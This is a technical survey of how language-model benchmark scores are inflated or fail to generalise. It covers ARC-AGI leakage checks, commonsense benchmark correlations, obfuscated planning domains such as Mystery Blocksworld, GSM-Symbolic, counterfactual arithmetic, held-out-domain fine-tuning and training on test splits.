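Keeping the test items secret prevents direct leaks, but models can still be trained on similar puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation believes such training has inflated scores on the secret tasks of ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2.

*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt gave each grid as rows of digits and did not mention ARC or any colours, so a solver could not learn from it which colour ARC uses for each digit. In its reasoning, the model nevertheless called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours ARC uses for those digits.

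The model must have been trained on some ARC material, and it recognised the format from the layout alone. This does not mean that it had seen any of the secret tasks. The foundation publishes training tasks so that people and systems can learn the format, and knowing that 3 is green does not help anyone find the rule of a puzzle. The colours are a sign of exposure to ARC material, but they do not show how much of it the model was trained on, which could be anything from a few web pages to millions of generated puzzles.

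Chollet and colleagues accept most of this, but they cannot measure how much the overfitting helped. They also think the models' progress on ARC was partly real, because a model must have some ability to adapt before training on one set of puzzles can help it with another. Evaluators would need a similar model that had not been trained on such puzzles, or new puzzles that were equally hard but unlike the public ones, to find out how much of the score came from this training. ARC Prize Foundation now recommends that designers make their secret tasks different in kind from the public examples. ARC-AGI-3 does this, but it changes so much else that a lower score on it does not show how inflated the earlier scores were.

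ARC Prize Foundation's *Official Testing Policy* distinguishes public tasks, which anyone can download, from semi-private tasks, which the foundation uses to test leading models. The foundation has to send the semi-private tasks to the companies that run the models. These companies agree not to keep the tasks, but the foundation accepts that some may leak over time. To detect leaks, it tracks the gap between each model's public and semi-private scores. Developers can train on the public tasks, so the public scores are more likely to be inflated. If the gap shrinks from one model to the next, the semi-private tasks may have become exposed as well.

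The foundation accepts a new score for a system submitted by an outside developer only if the system's results on the public and semi-private sets are close enough. They can differ by up to 10 points on ARC-AGI-1, where the public tasks are easier, and by up to 3 points on ARC-AGI-2, where the two sets are closely matched. The limit for ARC-AGI-3 is 15 points because the public games are harder.

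The gap can also shrink because a model solves nearly everything, which brings both scores close to 100%. Chance affects the gap too. ARC-AGI-2 has 120 semi-private tasks, so for a system that solves half of them the standard error is about 4.6 points, more than the permitted difference. And the gap would not reveal the kind of overfitting that the foundation suspects, because practice on millions of similar puzzles would raise the public and semi-private scores together.

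### Predicting performance on different tasks

Testing a model on new items of the same kind shows at most that its score is accurate for that kind of problem. People who use benchmarks to choose a model usually want to know whether a higher-scoring model will also be better at other tasks that need the same ability. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Gevers and Daelemans, 2026) tested this for common sense, meaning everyday knowledge about people, objects and events.

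The researchers tested 23 open-weight models from six families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on four popular commonsense benchmarks. These included HellaSwag, in which models choose the most plausible continuation of an everyday situation, and WinoGrande, in which they work out what an ambiguous word refers to. The researchers also used revised versions of all four, intended to correct known faults. They then gave the models eight other tasks that call for similar knowledge, such as working out what a person with a mistaken belief would think, following physical changes through a story, and recognising sarcasm or indirect requests. Three further benchmarks, on grammar, on mathematics and logic, and on graduate-level science, served as controls for general ability.

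The main measure was Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two tests rank the models in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated, and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other. WinoGrande correlated at 0.88 with the task on mistaken beliefs. The commonsense benchmarks also predicted performance on the physical stories and, to some extent, on sarcasm. On four of the eight tasks, including indirect requests, no positive correlation was statistically significant. On implicature (working out what a speaker implies without saying it), several correlations were negative, so models with better commonsense scores tended to do worse.

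This affects anyone choosing a model from a leaderboard. On average, a model's rank differed by six places out of 23 between a commonsense benchmark and one of the other tasks, and few models were in the top three on both. Correcting the benchmarks did not bring these rankings closer together. The revised versions mostly ranked the models as the originals had, and the one that changed the ranking most, a paraphrased WinoGrande, correlated at only 0.35 with the task on mistaken beliefs.

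Gevers and Daelemans then tested whether the successful predictions had anything to do with common sense. When they controlled for model size, model family and scores on the control benchmarks, none of the correlations remained significant, but with only 23 models this analysis could easily miss a real effect. They also fitted a statistical model to five families and used it to predict the scores of the sixth. They measured its accuracy by *R*², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. Adding commonsense scores to model size and control scores raised *R*² from −0.28 to 0.48 for mistaken beliefs and from 0.04 to 0.45 for physical stories, so the commonsense scores did provide some extra information about these two tasks.

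The benchmarks' labels were a poor guide to which tasks their scores would predict. If a social benchmark measured social common sense in particular, its scores should have predicted performance on social tasks better than on physical ones. Overall, though, benchmarks correlated more weakly with tasks from their own area than with tasks from other areas. Gevers and Daelemans conclude that commonsense benchmarks provide evidence about some tasks but not about common sense in general.

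Noise may explain some of the missing correlations. One of the eight tasks had only 31 questions and another had 60, and random error in the scores pulls correlations towards zero. The study also used older open models, so the pattern may differ among today's leading systems.

Some research supports treating a high benchmark score as a sign of broad ability. Ilić (2023), in *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models*, used factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a small number of underlying quantities that would explain why scores on different tests rise and fall together. On two public leaderboards, one with 1,232 models and the other with 88, a single factor accounted for 85% of the variation in performance. If so, a model that does well on one of these benchmarks will probably do well on the others. Burnell and colleagues (2023) instead found separate factors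 for reasoning, comprehension and basic language modelling across 29 models and 27 tasks.

The two lines of research conflict less than they seem to. Gevers and Daelemans found that the control benchmark on mathematics and logic also predicted performance on tests about mistaken beliefs, as expected if both depend on general ability. The negative correlations for implicature are harder to reconcile with a single factor. A likely explanation is that the factor is strongest among similar benchmarks. The larger leaderboard in Ilić's study consisted of multiple-choice tests, and its models varied widely in size, which tends to make all scores move together.

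A general factor also does not explain why some models are better at everything. Larger developers may build more capable models, but they may also have the resources to give their models more practice on every popular benchmark, and either would produce the same correlations. The factor is more useful for finding exceptions. If a model does far better on one benchmark than its other scores would predict, evaluators have reason to suspect that it has overfitted to that benchmark. Liang and colleagues used similar reasoning when they compared SWE-bench Verified with tasks from other projects.

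## The same problems with altered names, numbers and wording

Evaluators can keep the old items and change only features that should not matter to a solver working from the stated rules. They then don't have to write new items and check that they are as hard as the old ones. In a planning problem, these features are the names of the objects, relations and actions. In a school mathematics problem, they are the characters' names and, within limits, the numbers. If the score falls, some of the original performance probably depended on what the evaluators changed.

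In planning, the usual change is obfuscation, which replaces meaningful names with arbitrary symbols and keeps the structure of the problem. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, used two disguises for Blocksworld, one made of misleading English words and one made of random strings. Picking up a block from the table looks like this in each version:

| | Plain | Misleading words | Random strings |
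|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Pick up block A | Attack object A | u64y1a9apusmslxb object_0 |
| What must hold first | Nothing is on A, A is on the table, the hand is empty | Province A, Planet A, Harmony | tv30k33pzoulq16w object_0, af9tse23ljclsqad object_0, cql4o62p1yeke3ok |
| What holds afterwards | The hand holds A | Pain A | a46zhwykn6jvbabk object_0 |

In the version with misleading words, the six-step plan for a tower with A on B and B on C reads: feast C from A, succumb C, attack B, overcome B from C, attack A, overcome A from B. A conventional planner doesn't use the meanings of names, so all three versions are the same problem to it. A person could solve the disguised versions with pencil and paper, but would probably take longer and make more mistakes.

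### From near zero to partial recovery

*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) examines whether language models plan from the rules in the prompt or draw on what they already know about blocks and trucks. Its benchmark, also called PlanBench, contains plain and obfuscated versions of Blocksworld and of Logistics, a domain in which trucks and planes deliver packages. Researchers call the Blocksworld version with misleading words Mystery Blocksworld. The name comes from Drew McDermott's Mystery domain, but *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) explains that the team disguised Blocksworld instead because they already had results for the plain version.

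In the first tests, GPT-3 solved none of 600 Mystery problems, and InstructGPT-3 solved seven. These scores are weak evidence about the effect of altering names, because the models also did poorly on the plain problems. In PlanBench, InstructGPT-3 solved 41 of the 600 plain problems.

GPT-4 solved 34.3% of the plain Blocksworld problems and 4.3% of the disguised ones, called Mystery Blocksworld. Two later models solved many more of the plain problems but fewer of the disguised ones. Meta's LLaMA 3.1 405B solved 62.6% and 0.8% respectively, and Claude 3 Opus solved 59.3% of the plain problems and none of the disguised ones. No model of that generation reached 5% on Mystery Blocksworld.

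Valmeekam and colleagues also told GPT-4 what the altered words meant, for example that "Harmony" meant an empty hand and that attacking an object meant picking up a block. They suggested translating the problem, solving it and translating the answer back. Language models are good at translating between equivalent descriptions, so a model that could combine this skill with its ability on plain Blocksworld should have recovered most of its score, but GPT-4 scored only 10%.

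Misleading words can also cause failures unrelated to planning. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro produced no answers to the Mystery problems because its safety filter rated the exchange as possibly dangerous, presumably due to words such as "attack" and "pain". Random strings avoid this, although they may be harder for a model to copy and tell apart.

The first substantial progress came in September 2024 with OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, which have chain of thought built in. Valmeekam and colleagues tested them about a week after their release. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) added the Logistics domain and some missing results for o1-mini.

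| Problems | o1-preview | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, plain | 97.8% | 56.6% |
| Blocksworld, misleading words | 52.8% | 19.1% |
| Blocksworld, random strings | 37.3% | 3.5% |
| Logistics, plain | 94% | not tested |
| Logistics, random strings | 52% | not tested |

The conventional planner Fast Downward solved every problem in all five rows, so none of the failures can be due to unsolvable tasks.

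The researchers introduced the random strings because the Mystery vocabulary had been public for two years and could have entered o1's training data. That could explain the further fall from 52.8% to 37.3%, but the strings may also be harder to handle than words, and the researchers changed the prompt format at the same time.

o1-preview also took longer on the disguised problems. It averaged 40 seconds per problem on plain Blocksworld, 83 with misleading words and 111 with random strings. It marked 11.5% of the solvable random-string problems as impossible, but none of the plain ones.

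o1-preview also did poorly on larger problems in plain Blocksworld, solving only 23.6% of 110 problems that had 6 to 20 blocks and needed at least 20 steps. Its score dropped more on these than on either disguised version. Its 97.8% on small problems was therefore a poor guide to how well it could plan, even in a familiar vocabulary.

### Eight competition domains

Corrêa and colleagues tested newer models on much larger problems. They took eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition and generated 45 new tasks in each, 360 in all. The domains are Blocksworld, Childsnack (making sandwiches for children with allergies), Floortile (robots painting a pattern on a floor), Miconic (running a lift), Rovers (exploring a planet), Sokoban (pushing boxes around a grid), Spanner (collecting spanners to tighten nuts) and Transport (delivering packages). For the obfuscated version, they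 replaced every action, relation and object name with a random string. Each model had one attempt per task and no tools, and the validator VAL checked every plan.

The researchers compared the models with three conventional planners. DecStar and Scorpion Maidu each won a track of the 2023 competition, and LAMA is a common baseline in studies of language models. Each planner had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task.

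| System | Solved, standard | Solved, obfuscated | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13% |
| DecStar (planner) | 227 | 227 | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | −12% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |

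As in earlier results, GPT-4.1 lost what little planning ability it had when the names were disguised. Gemini 3.1 Pro, however, solved only three fewer tasks than the best planner when random strings replaced the names. This is strong evidence against the view that language models plan only by associating familiar words, at least for this model.

The ranking of models and planners is less certain, because it depends on the choice of domains. On the standard tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro beat the planner Scorpion Maidu by 44 to 23 in Childsnack and by 45 to 30 in Spanner, both of which involve repetitive patterns of action. The planner won by 31 to 16 in Rovers and by 45 to 36 in Miconic. It also needed only one processor core, while the models ran on large clusters.

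Besides the two PDDL files, the prompt gave the models a worked example from each of two other domains and a checklist of common pitfalls, such as using an action in a state that does not allow it. This help can't explain the difference between the standard and obfuscated scores if both conditions received it, but the scores only show how the models perform with it. It may also have helped more in some domains than in others, since one of the worked examples came from Logistics, which resembles Transport.

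### How much the names contribute

The percentages in the table suggest that models rely on familiar names to different degrees, and that this reliance is partly separate from overall ability. GPT-5 solved many more standard tasks than Gemini 2.5 Pro but lost more than twice as large a share of them under obfuscation. Reliance also varies by domain. Obfuscation reduced the number of tasks DeepSeek-R1 solved from 19 to 3 in Blocksworld, but only from 38 to 34 in Spanner.

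Success rates can understate the effect of missing names if a model compensates by reasoning at greater length. Gemini 3.1 Pro generated substantially more reasoning text on the obfuscated tasks and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens (pieces of words). The small drop therefore shows that the model could usually manage without the names, but not that the names made no difference. The drop might have been larger with a lower limit.

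*When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* measured the effect more gradually. The researchers gave an older open-weight model, Qwen 2.5-72B, the same 40 Blocksworld tasks five times, each time replacing a larger share of the relation and action names with meaningless ones:

| Names replaced | Valid plans |
|---|---|
| 0% | 67.5% |
| 25% | 62.5% |
| 50% | 47.5% |
| 75% | 37.5% |
| 100% | 40.0% |

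The structure of the tasks and the length of their shortest plans stayed the same throughout, so only the names can explain a real decline. The number of tasks solved fell from 27 to 16. With so few tasks, the small rise at the end is probably noise, and the 95% confidence intervals for the first and last rows overlap slightly.

To measure difficulty from structure alone, the same study used an old planning heuristic that estimates how far a problem is from its goal by ignoring everything that actions undo. In three domains, the heuristic ranked problems in nearly the same order as their shortest plan lengths, with an average correlation of 0.93. Renaming doesn't change the estimate, so an evaluator can use it to gauge how long a plan has to be but not how badly unfamiliar names will affect a particular model.

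Using the same tasks in every condition was important. In a separate comparison, the researchers generated different problems for Blocksworld and Mystery, with 40 tasks in each set, and Qwen 2.5-72B scored 30% on Blocksworld and 35% on Mystery. This result does not show that the disguise did no harm, because the problems differed and chance alone could easily produce a five-point gap.

A drop can also occur because the model knows what to do but writes it in the wrong vocabulary. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* counted a plan as a failure if it used an action name that was not in the renamed domain. *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024) describes an extreme case, a model that its developers had fine-tuned on planning problems but never on obfuscated ones. It tended to ignore the disguised rules and answer with ordinary Blocksworld actions, and none of its plans was valid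 or even executable. Such a model has tied its skill to particular words. (Some developers try to prevent this by using arbitrary symbols during training as well.)

### Recognising a disguised domain

A drop may be small because the model recognises the domain from its structure and applies a strategy it already knows, rather than planning from the rules. In Blocksworld, for instance, a solver can always put every block on the table and then build the goal towers from the bottom up. Gemini 3.1 Pro often did this on the standard tasks. A model can still use this strategy when the names are random, once it has worked out that the objects are blocks.

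Corrêa and colleagues could check for this because Gemini models expose their reasoning. Gemini 3.1 Pro consistently identified four of the disguised domains: Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport. In Sokoban, it inferred from the rules alone that the task involved pushing boxes around a grid. It never identified Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers or Spanner.

After obfuscation, the model solved 7 fewer tasks in the four domains it identified (97, down from 104) and 7 fewer in the four it did not (134, down from 141, with losses of 4, 1, 1 and 1). If recognition had kept the score up, the model should have lost much more in the domains it did not identify. Recognition therefore does not seem to explain most of its success on the obfuscated tasks.

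The losses in individual domains are too small to interpret, since each model had only one attempt per task. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved four more Transport tasks with the disguise than without it, and Gemini 3 Pro solved four more Blocksworld tasks. The written reasoning is also imperfect evidence, because a model might benefit from a familiar structure without naming the domain. All eight domains come from a public competition, so the models had probably seen their rules in training, and renaming does not remove that exposure.

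In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026), Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues at Google DeepMind went further and rewrote Blocksworld as a problem about a graph, a network of points joined by arrows. The table became a root node, each tower became a branch, and the hand became a "transfer node" with room for one item. Taking a block off another became detaching a node from its parent. The new names still mean something, but they no longer suggest stacking or gravity.

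They tested Gemini 3 Pro on problems that required building a new tower from blocks in many other towers. With the usual description, the model found the shortest possible plan for some problems with more than 100 blocks to move into the new tower. With the graph description, it still found shortest plans, but it failed occasionally from about 90 blocks and consistently after 150. In another series, the number, height and contents of the towers all grew together. The largest problems the model solved in that series used the graph description, but its errors also began earlier with that description.

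Bohnet and colleagues regard this as evidence of genuine structural reasoning. The model was not relying on words like "stack" and "table". But one procedure solves all these problems: clear whatever lies on top of each wanted block, then stack the wanted blocks in order. The researchers also tried a variant of the usual Blocksworld problems with two wanted blocks in each tower, where this procedure works less well. The model solved about the same share of problems, roughly 58%, but its plan was the shortest possible in only 10% of them, compared with 21% before. This would fit a model that carries out a familiar procedure reliably but is worse at finding a new one.

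### School mathematics with new names and numbers

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) applied the design to mathematics by turning 100 GSM8K questions into templates. A template might have somebody share *n* apples equally among *k* friends, where *k* must divide *n* so that the answer is a whole number. The researchers generated 50 versions of each template, giving 50 sets of 100 questions, and tested 25 models. They kept the numbers close to the original range to avoid making the arithmetic much harder. They also checked a question by hand for mistakes if fewer than two models could answer it.

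The researchers reported that scores on these questions varied from set to set, by more than 12 percentage points for Gemma2-9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original questions was above the middle of the scores on the new sets. Changing only the names affected scores less than changing the numbers. The researchers suggested contamination as one explanation for the higher original scores. More generally, they suggested that models imitate reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically.

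In *Towards more rigorous evaluations* (2024), Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov objected to the study's statistics and used the study as an example of why research on language models needs basic statistical tests. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of answering any question correctly. Its score on a set of 100 questions then has a standard error of 4 percentage points. The best and worst scores on 50 such sets will typically differ by about 4.5 standard errors, or 18 points, so gaps of 12 or 15 points are not surprising for such a model.

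Each model always chose its most likely next word, so when it solved one version of a question and failed another, the changed names or numbers caused the difference, not random sampling. A model that understood a problem type either completely or not at all would not vary in this way. But any model that is right 80% of the time on every type will show this much variation, so the spread adds little to the average score.

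The drop from the original questions has a similar problem. Each model's original score comes from a single set of 100 questions, so for a model near 80%, a drop of less than about 8 points could be chance. The pattern across models doesn't establish memorisation either, because they all answered the same 100 questions. If those happened to be slightly easier than their variants, nearly every model would do better on them without having memorised anything. The probability of 21 or more of 25 models doing better on the original questions by chance is about 1 in 2,200, but that calculation assumes that the models are independent and that each is equally likely to do better or worse.

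The drop was negligible for some models, including GPT-4o, one of the strongest at the time, and the small Llama3-8b. The results are therefore hard to interpret as a limit of language models in general, and they agree with the GSM1k finding that leading models' GSM8K scores were mostly sound.

Mirzadeh and colleagues also made the questions longer, and scores fell as the number of clauses grew. This drop is weaker evidence that models rely on familiar material, because longer problems are harder for any solver that sometimes makes mistakes. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will solve 86% of three-step problems but only 74% of six-step ones.

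### Irrelevant clauses and changed rules

In *GSM-Symbolic*, the most striking result was that adding a clause that sounds relevant but does not affect the answer lowered scores by up to 65%. For example, a question about how many apples a shop sold over two days might mention that five of them were smaller than the rest, and a model might wrongly subtract the five. Showing models worked examples with similar distractions did little to help.

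A drop this large is far beyond chance, but its cause is not obvious. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that the models had trained on questions in which every piece of information was needed. This is usually true of school problems, so a model could learn to use every number. That habit would raise its score on GSM8K and lower it elsewhere, which makes it a form of benchmark overfitting. Pupils can acquire the same habit, and someone who subtracts the small apples may have misjudged what the question required despite being able to do the arithmetic.

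*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a LessWrong post, notes that people still often cite the study. The study's models date from 2024, so the 65% figure is not a measure of current ones. More recent models still score somewhat lower when evaluators disguise familiar material, as GPT-5.1 did on the disguised SWE-bench projects.

Evaluators can also change a rule of the task while keeping the method for solving it. Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, call such problems counterfactual tasks. One is adding two-digit numbers in a base other than ten. In base 9, the digits run from 0 to 8 and a column carries when it reaches nine. To add 75 and 48, a solver works out that 5 + 8 is 14 in base 9, writes 4 and carries 1. Then 7 + 4 + 1 is 13, so the answer is 134. A solver who uses base 10 by mistake will answer 123.

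Changing the number base of an addition problem gives the evaluator more information than changing the names in it, because a model that still adds in base 10 will give one particular wrong answer. The evaluator can count how often a model gives the base-10 sum and separate those errors from ordinary slips.

Wu and colleagues used bases 8, 9, 11 and 16. Bases 8 and 16 are common in computing, while 9 and 11 are rare, so comparing them can show whether familiarity matters when the method is the same. The researchers also checked that the models understood each base by asking which number comes next (in base 9, 20 follows 18). This is a positive control for the instructions, because a model that passes has at least grasped how the numbers work.

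According to *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (2023), the models did consistently and substantially worse on counterfactual tasks, such as addition in base 9, even though they understood the instructions. The models of 2023 had evidently not learned addition as a general procedure that works in any base, and many adults haven't either. A person who understands carrying but has only practised in base 10 will also be slower and less accurate in base 9. Researchers have had a similar dispute about letter-string analogies in an altered alphabet.

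The size of the drop in performance is therefore more informative than whether there is a drop. A model that falls to the level of guessing can use its skill only in the familiar version, while one that falls from 98% to 80% has a method that carries over but is less reliable without practice. Giving both models more time or worked examples in the new base would help to tell them apart, since a model with a general method should regain accuracy with a little practice.

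## Models trained on some domains and tested on others

Researchers who train a model themselves know what they trained it on, so they can test it on a domain they left out. This is harder for the model than new items from a domain it was trained on, where it can reuse a procedure it has already learned. In a held-out domain, it has only the rules in the prompt and whatever it has learned about planning in general.

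Testing a model on domains left out of the researchers' training examples does not fully rule out earlier exposure to those domains. Researchers usually start with a model that a company has already trained on web text, then train it further on their own examples, which is called fine-tuning. The standard planning domains have been public for years, so the model may have met them before fine-tuning. That earlier exposure might explain a model's success. It is less of a problem for interpreting failure, because a model that fails does so despite any help from the exposure.

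### Ten planning domains and two new ones

Belcamino and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-3-1.7B, an open model with 1.7 billion parameters. They generated 40,000 problems, 4,000 in each of ten domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. A conventional planner solved the problems and VAL checked the plans. The model learned to write the planner's plan from the domain and task files.

The researchers then tested it on 100 new problems from each of the ten domains, and on 250 problems each from two domains they had left out, Rover and Briefcase. They also trained three variants:

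- **Anonymised names.** Arbitrary symbols such as "a_0" gradually replaced the names of actions, relations and objects during training. Each problem got its own symbols, so the model could not learn what a symbol meant from other problems.
- **Compact format.** The plans had no step numbers, brackets or end marker. A program put these back before VAL checked the plan.
- **Validator reward.** After one pass through the compact examples, the model switched to RLVR, with VAL's verdicts as the reward.

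The table gives the valid plan rate in percent:

| Domain | Standard | Anonymised names | Compact format | Validator reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ferry | 99 | 96 | 95 | 92 |
| Floortile | 100 | 93 | 73 | 80 |
| Blocksworld | 90 | 100 | 4 | 92 |
| Childsnack | 91 | 90 | 95 | 88 |
| Spanner | 100 | 98 | 100 | 99 |
| Satellite | 16 | 13 | 16 | 34 |
| Maintenance | 98 | 0 | 99 | 98 |
| Parking | 56 | 45 | 62 | 14 |
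| Transport | 84 | 86 | 88 | 91 |
| Miconic | 95 | 93 | 90 | 93 |
| **Average of the ten** | 82.9 | 71.4 | 72.2 | 78.1 |
| **Rover and Briefcase** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Belcamino and colleagues conclude from the lower averages in the second and third columns that the model depended heavily on names and formatting, but most of each drop comes from one domain. Maintenance accounts for 9.8 of the 11.5 points lost with anonymised names, and Blocksworld for 8.6 of the 10.7 points lost with the compact format. Without that domain, the average fell by about 2 points in each case. The Blocksworld score also varied widely under standard training, from 96% after one pass through the data to 50% after two and 90% after three. The researchers trained each variant only once, so a large drop in one domain could be due to chance.

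The anonymised variant solved all 100 new Blocksworld problems, even though the symbols were different each time, but none in Rover or Briefcase. A model can therefore pass an obfuscation test in a domain it was trained on and still be unable to plan with new rules.

Although the model scored 0%, its failed plans had correct syntax, used the right kinds of object for each action, and seldom broke a precondition. But they went round in loops or wandered without getting closer to the goal. The model seems to have learned something general about which actions are legal, which the score doesn't measure, but not how to choose among them in a new domain.

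The score of zero is a precise estimate for these two domains, because a model that could solve even 0.6% of such problems would fail all 500 only about 5% of the time. The score is much weaker evidence about other domains, because a model that could plan in half of all domains would still fail in both of two randomly chosen ones a quarter of the time. Belcamino and colleagues suggest that a larger model, or many more training domains, might produce a different result.

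Transfer can be much better when the model has less to work out. In *Training the Orchestrator* (2026), a model learned to direct a set of software agents in a planning pipeline, for example by choosing which agent should repair an error. The researchers held out four of eleven domains from training, and success rates in those four stayed within about 5 to 8 percentage points of those in the training domains. Choosing a repair agent is a similar decision in every domain, and the model did not have to find the plan itself.

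### Legal actions and reaching the goal

The split between legal and useful actions also appears inside fine-tuned planners. Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026), in *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, trained copies of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model on Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks and on a simplified version of Logistics. Some copies learned from a planner's plans. Others learned from random walks, short sequences of randomly chosen legal actions whose final state was treated as the goal. A third group learned from random walks that never returned to an earlier state. On new problems of the same size, these models reached the goal 99% of the time on average.

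The researchers then trained probes, which are simple classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input, to predict whether a next action was legal. The probes were almost perfect at this, however the model had been trained. They were less successful at identifying the state of the world. They could detect whether the hand was empty but could not accurately identify which block was on which.

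Next came Blocksworld problems with six to ten blocks:

| Training plans | Goal reached: 6 blocks | 8 blocks | 10 blocks | All actions legal: 6 blocks | 8 blocks | 10 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walks | 0% | 0% | 0% | 72% | 55% | 58% |
| Random walks without repeated states | 53% | 6% | 0% | 53% | 14% | 4% |
| Planner's plans | 59% | 14% | 6% | 64% | 23% | 10% |

The probes for legal actions still worked well on these larger problems, even for the models that never reached a goal. So a model can carry information about the rules in its activations without planning successfully. Probing alone does not show that the model uses this information, and Emami and colleagues did not test for a causal link.

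This is a weaker test of transfer than Belcamino's, because the rules stayed the same and only the number of blocks changed. It is also partly a test of length, because the random walks, which had at most five steps, gave the models trained on them no examples of reaching a distant goal.

### From puzzle generators to ARC-AGI

Nishat, Lehmann and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks*, looked for the same effect in grid puzzles. They used generators, programs that each produce many versions of one ARC puzzle by keeping its rule and changing features such as colours, positions and grid sizes. They fine-tuned three small models of different designs and tested them on new puzzles from the same generators, then on the original ARC-AGI evaluation puzzles.

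| Model | New puzzles from practised generators | ARC-AGI | Trained and tested on small grids | Trained on small grids, tested on large | Trained and tested on large grids |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 54.4% | 3.5% | 68.5% | 24.3% | 65% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 32.8% | 2.75% | 53.1% | 12.7% | 42.4% |
| T5Gemma | 21.1% | 2.0% | 64.4% | 5.9% | 33.9% |

The ARC-AGI scores are the best from several points in training, so if anything they overstate the models' performance. But ARC-AGI is both harder and new to the models, so it is unclear how much each difference contributed to the drop.

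The grid-size results are easier to interpret because the small and large puzzles came from the same generators. Models trained on large grids did far better on the large puzzles than models trained on small grids, so the large puzzles were not simply too hard for these models. Qwen3-1.7B lost 44 points when it was trained on small grids and tested on large ones, but only about 14 in the other direction. Its learning was tied to the size of the grids it was trained on, even though a person would probably regard the rule as the same.

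More variety in training helped to some extent. When Nishat and colleagues increased the number of generators from 60 to 193, Qwen3-1.7B's score rose from 39.3% to 51.6%. But they measured this on 50 generators that were in the training set throughout. Their benchmark can also test a model on generators it has not trained on, which would show whether variety improves transfer, but they did not report such a test.

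### Training on the test itself

Reinforcement learning raises a different question about ordinary held-out items. Many benchmarks supply their own training set as well as a test set, and researchers call the two parts splits. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, asked how much a model would gain by cheating, that is, by training directly on the test split. Their measure is the oracle performance gap:

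gap = (score after training on the test split − score after training on the training split) / score after training on the test split

Both scores come from the test split. A large gap means that having seen the test items is a big advantage. For the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, RLVR produced almost no gap on three of four benchmarks, and on the fourth the cheating model did slightly worse:

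| Benchmark | Before RLVR | Trained on the training split | Trained on the test split | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 88.4% | 91.1% | 91.8% | 0.7% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 68.8% | 74.8% | 74.4% | −0.5% |
| DeepScaler (competition mathematics) | 35.7% | 44.7% | 42.6% | −5.1% |
| HeadQA (medical examinations) | 52.2% | 75.1% | 75.6% | 0.7% |

Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, gave much larger gaps. On MATH, the model scored 42.0% after training on worked solutions from the training split and 64.2% after training on the test split, a relative gap of about 35%. Both scores are below the 68.8% the model started with, so this is not a clean comparison. The supervised training evidently made the model worse at mathematics while teaching it some of the test answers.

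Chen, Zhang and colleagues conclude that doing well on unseen items is no longer a sufficient test of generalisation for models trained with reinforcement learning. The small gap between splits does mean that the gains did not come from memorising particular items. The feedback in RLVR is only whether each attempt was right, which leaves less to memorise than a full solution does. But whatever the model learned applied equally well to both splits, and it could be a better method for such problems or just a habit that suits the benchmark. Testing on new items from the same source cannot distinguish between these. On HeadQA, the score had already reached 72.2% with a tenth of the training data, so the model got most of its 23-point gain from something it could learn quickly, which gives some reason to suspect a habit.

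In the same study, the researchers trained a model on 2,000 mathematics problems with similar content and tested it on five sets of 80 problems, each less similar to the training problems than the one before. Compared with the original model, it gained 17.5 points on the most similar set, 0.75 on the next and nothing on the third, and it lost 1.25 and 2.5 points on the last two. Chen, Zhang and colleagues describe the losses as harm from narrow training, but 2.5 points is two problems out of 80, so the evidence of harm is weaker than the evidence that the gain disappears.

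They also rewrote MATH problems to replace a standard rule with a false one, such as a different order of operations. The trained 7-billion-parameter model scored 41.2% on these and 74.8% on ordinary problems. In the example they describe, it ignored the new rule. They did not report the model's score on the altered problems before RLVR, so the result does not show whether the training made it less flexible.

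### Does mathematics training help in other subjects?

Much RLVR uses mathematics because programs can check the answers. If it improves reasoning in general, models trained this way should also do better in other subjects. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, found that models trained on mathematics by reinforcement learning often improved on other reasoning tasks and on tasks that need little reasoning. Models that learned mathematics by supervised fine-tuning often got worse at tasks that need little reasoning. They also found that reinforcement learning changed the models' internal representations much less, which may be why it did less damage.

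The benefit of training in other subjects depends on the subject tested. *When Domains Interact* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to mathematics, science, logic and puzzles, separately and in sequence. Models improved little at logic and puzzles after training in the other subjects. The paper suggests that both are rare in the text the models first learned from, so a model needs direct practice to improve at them. The order of training also mattered. A model trained on science and then mathematics scored 12.9 points lower in science than one trained on science alone, while training on mathematics and then science produced a 2.5-point gain.

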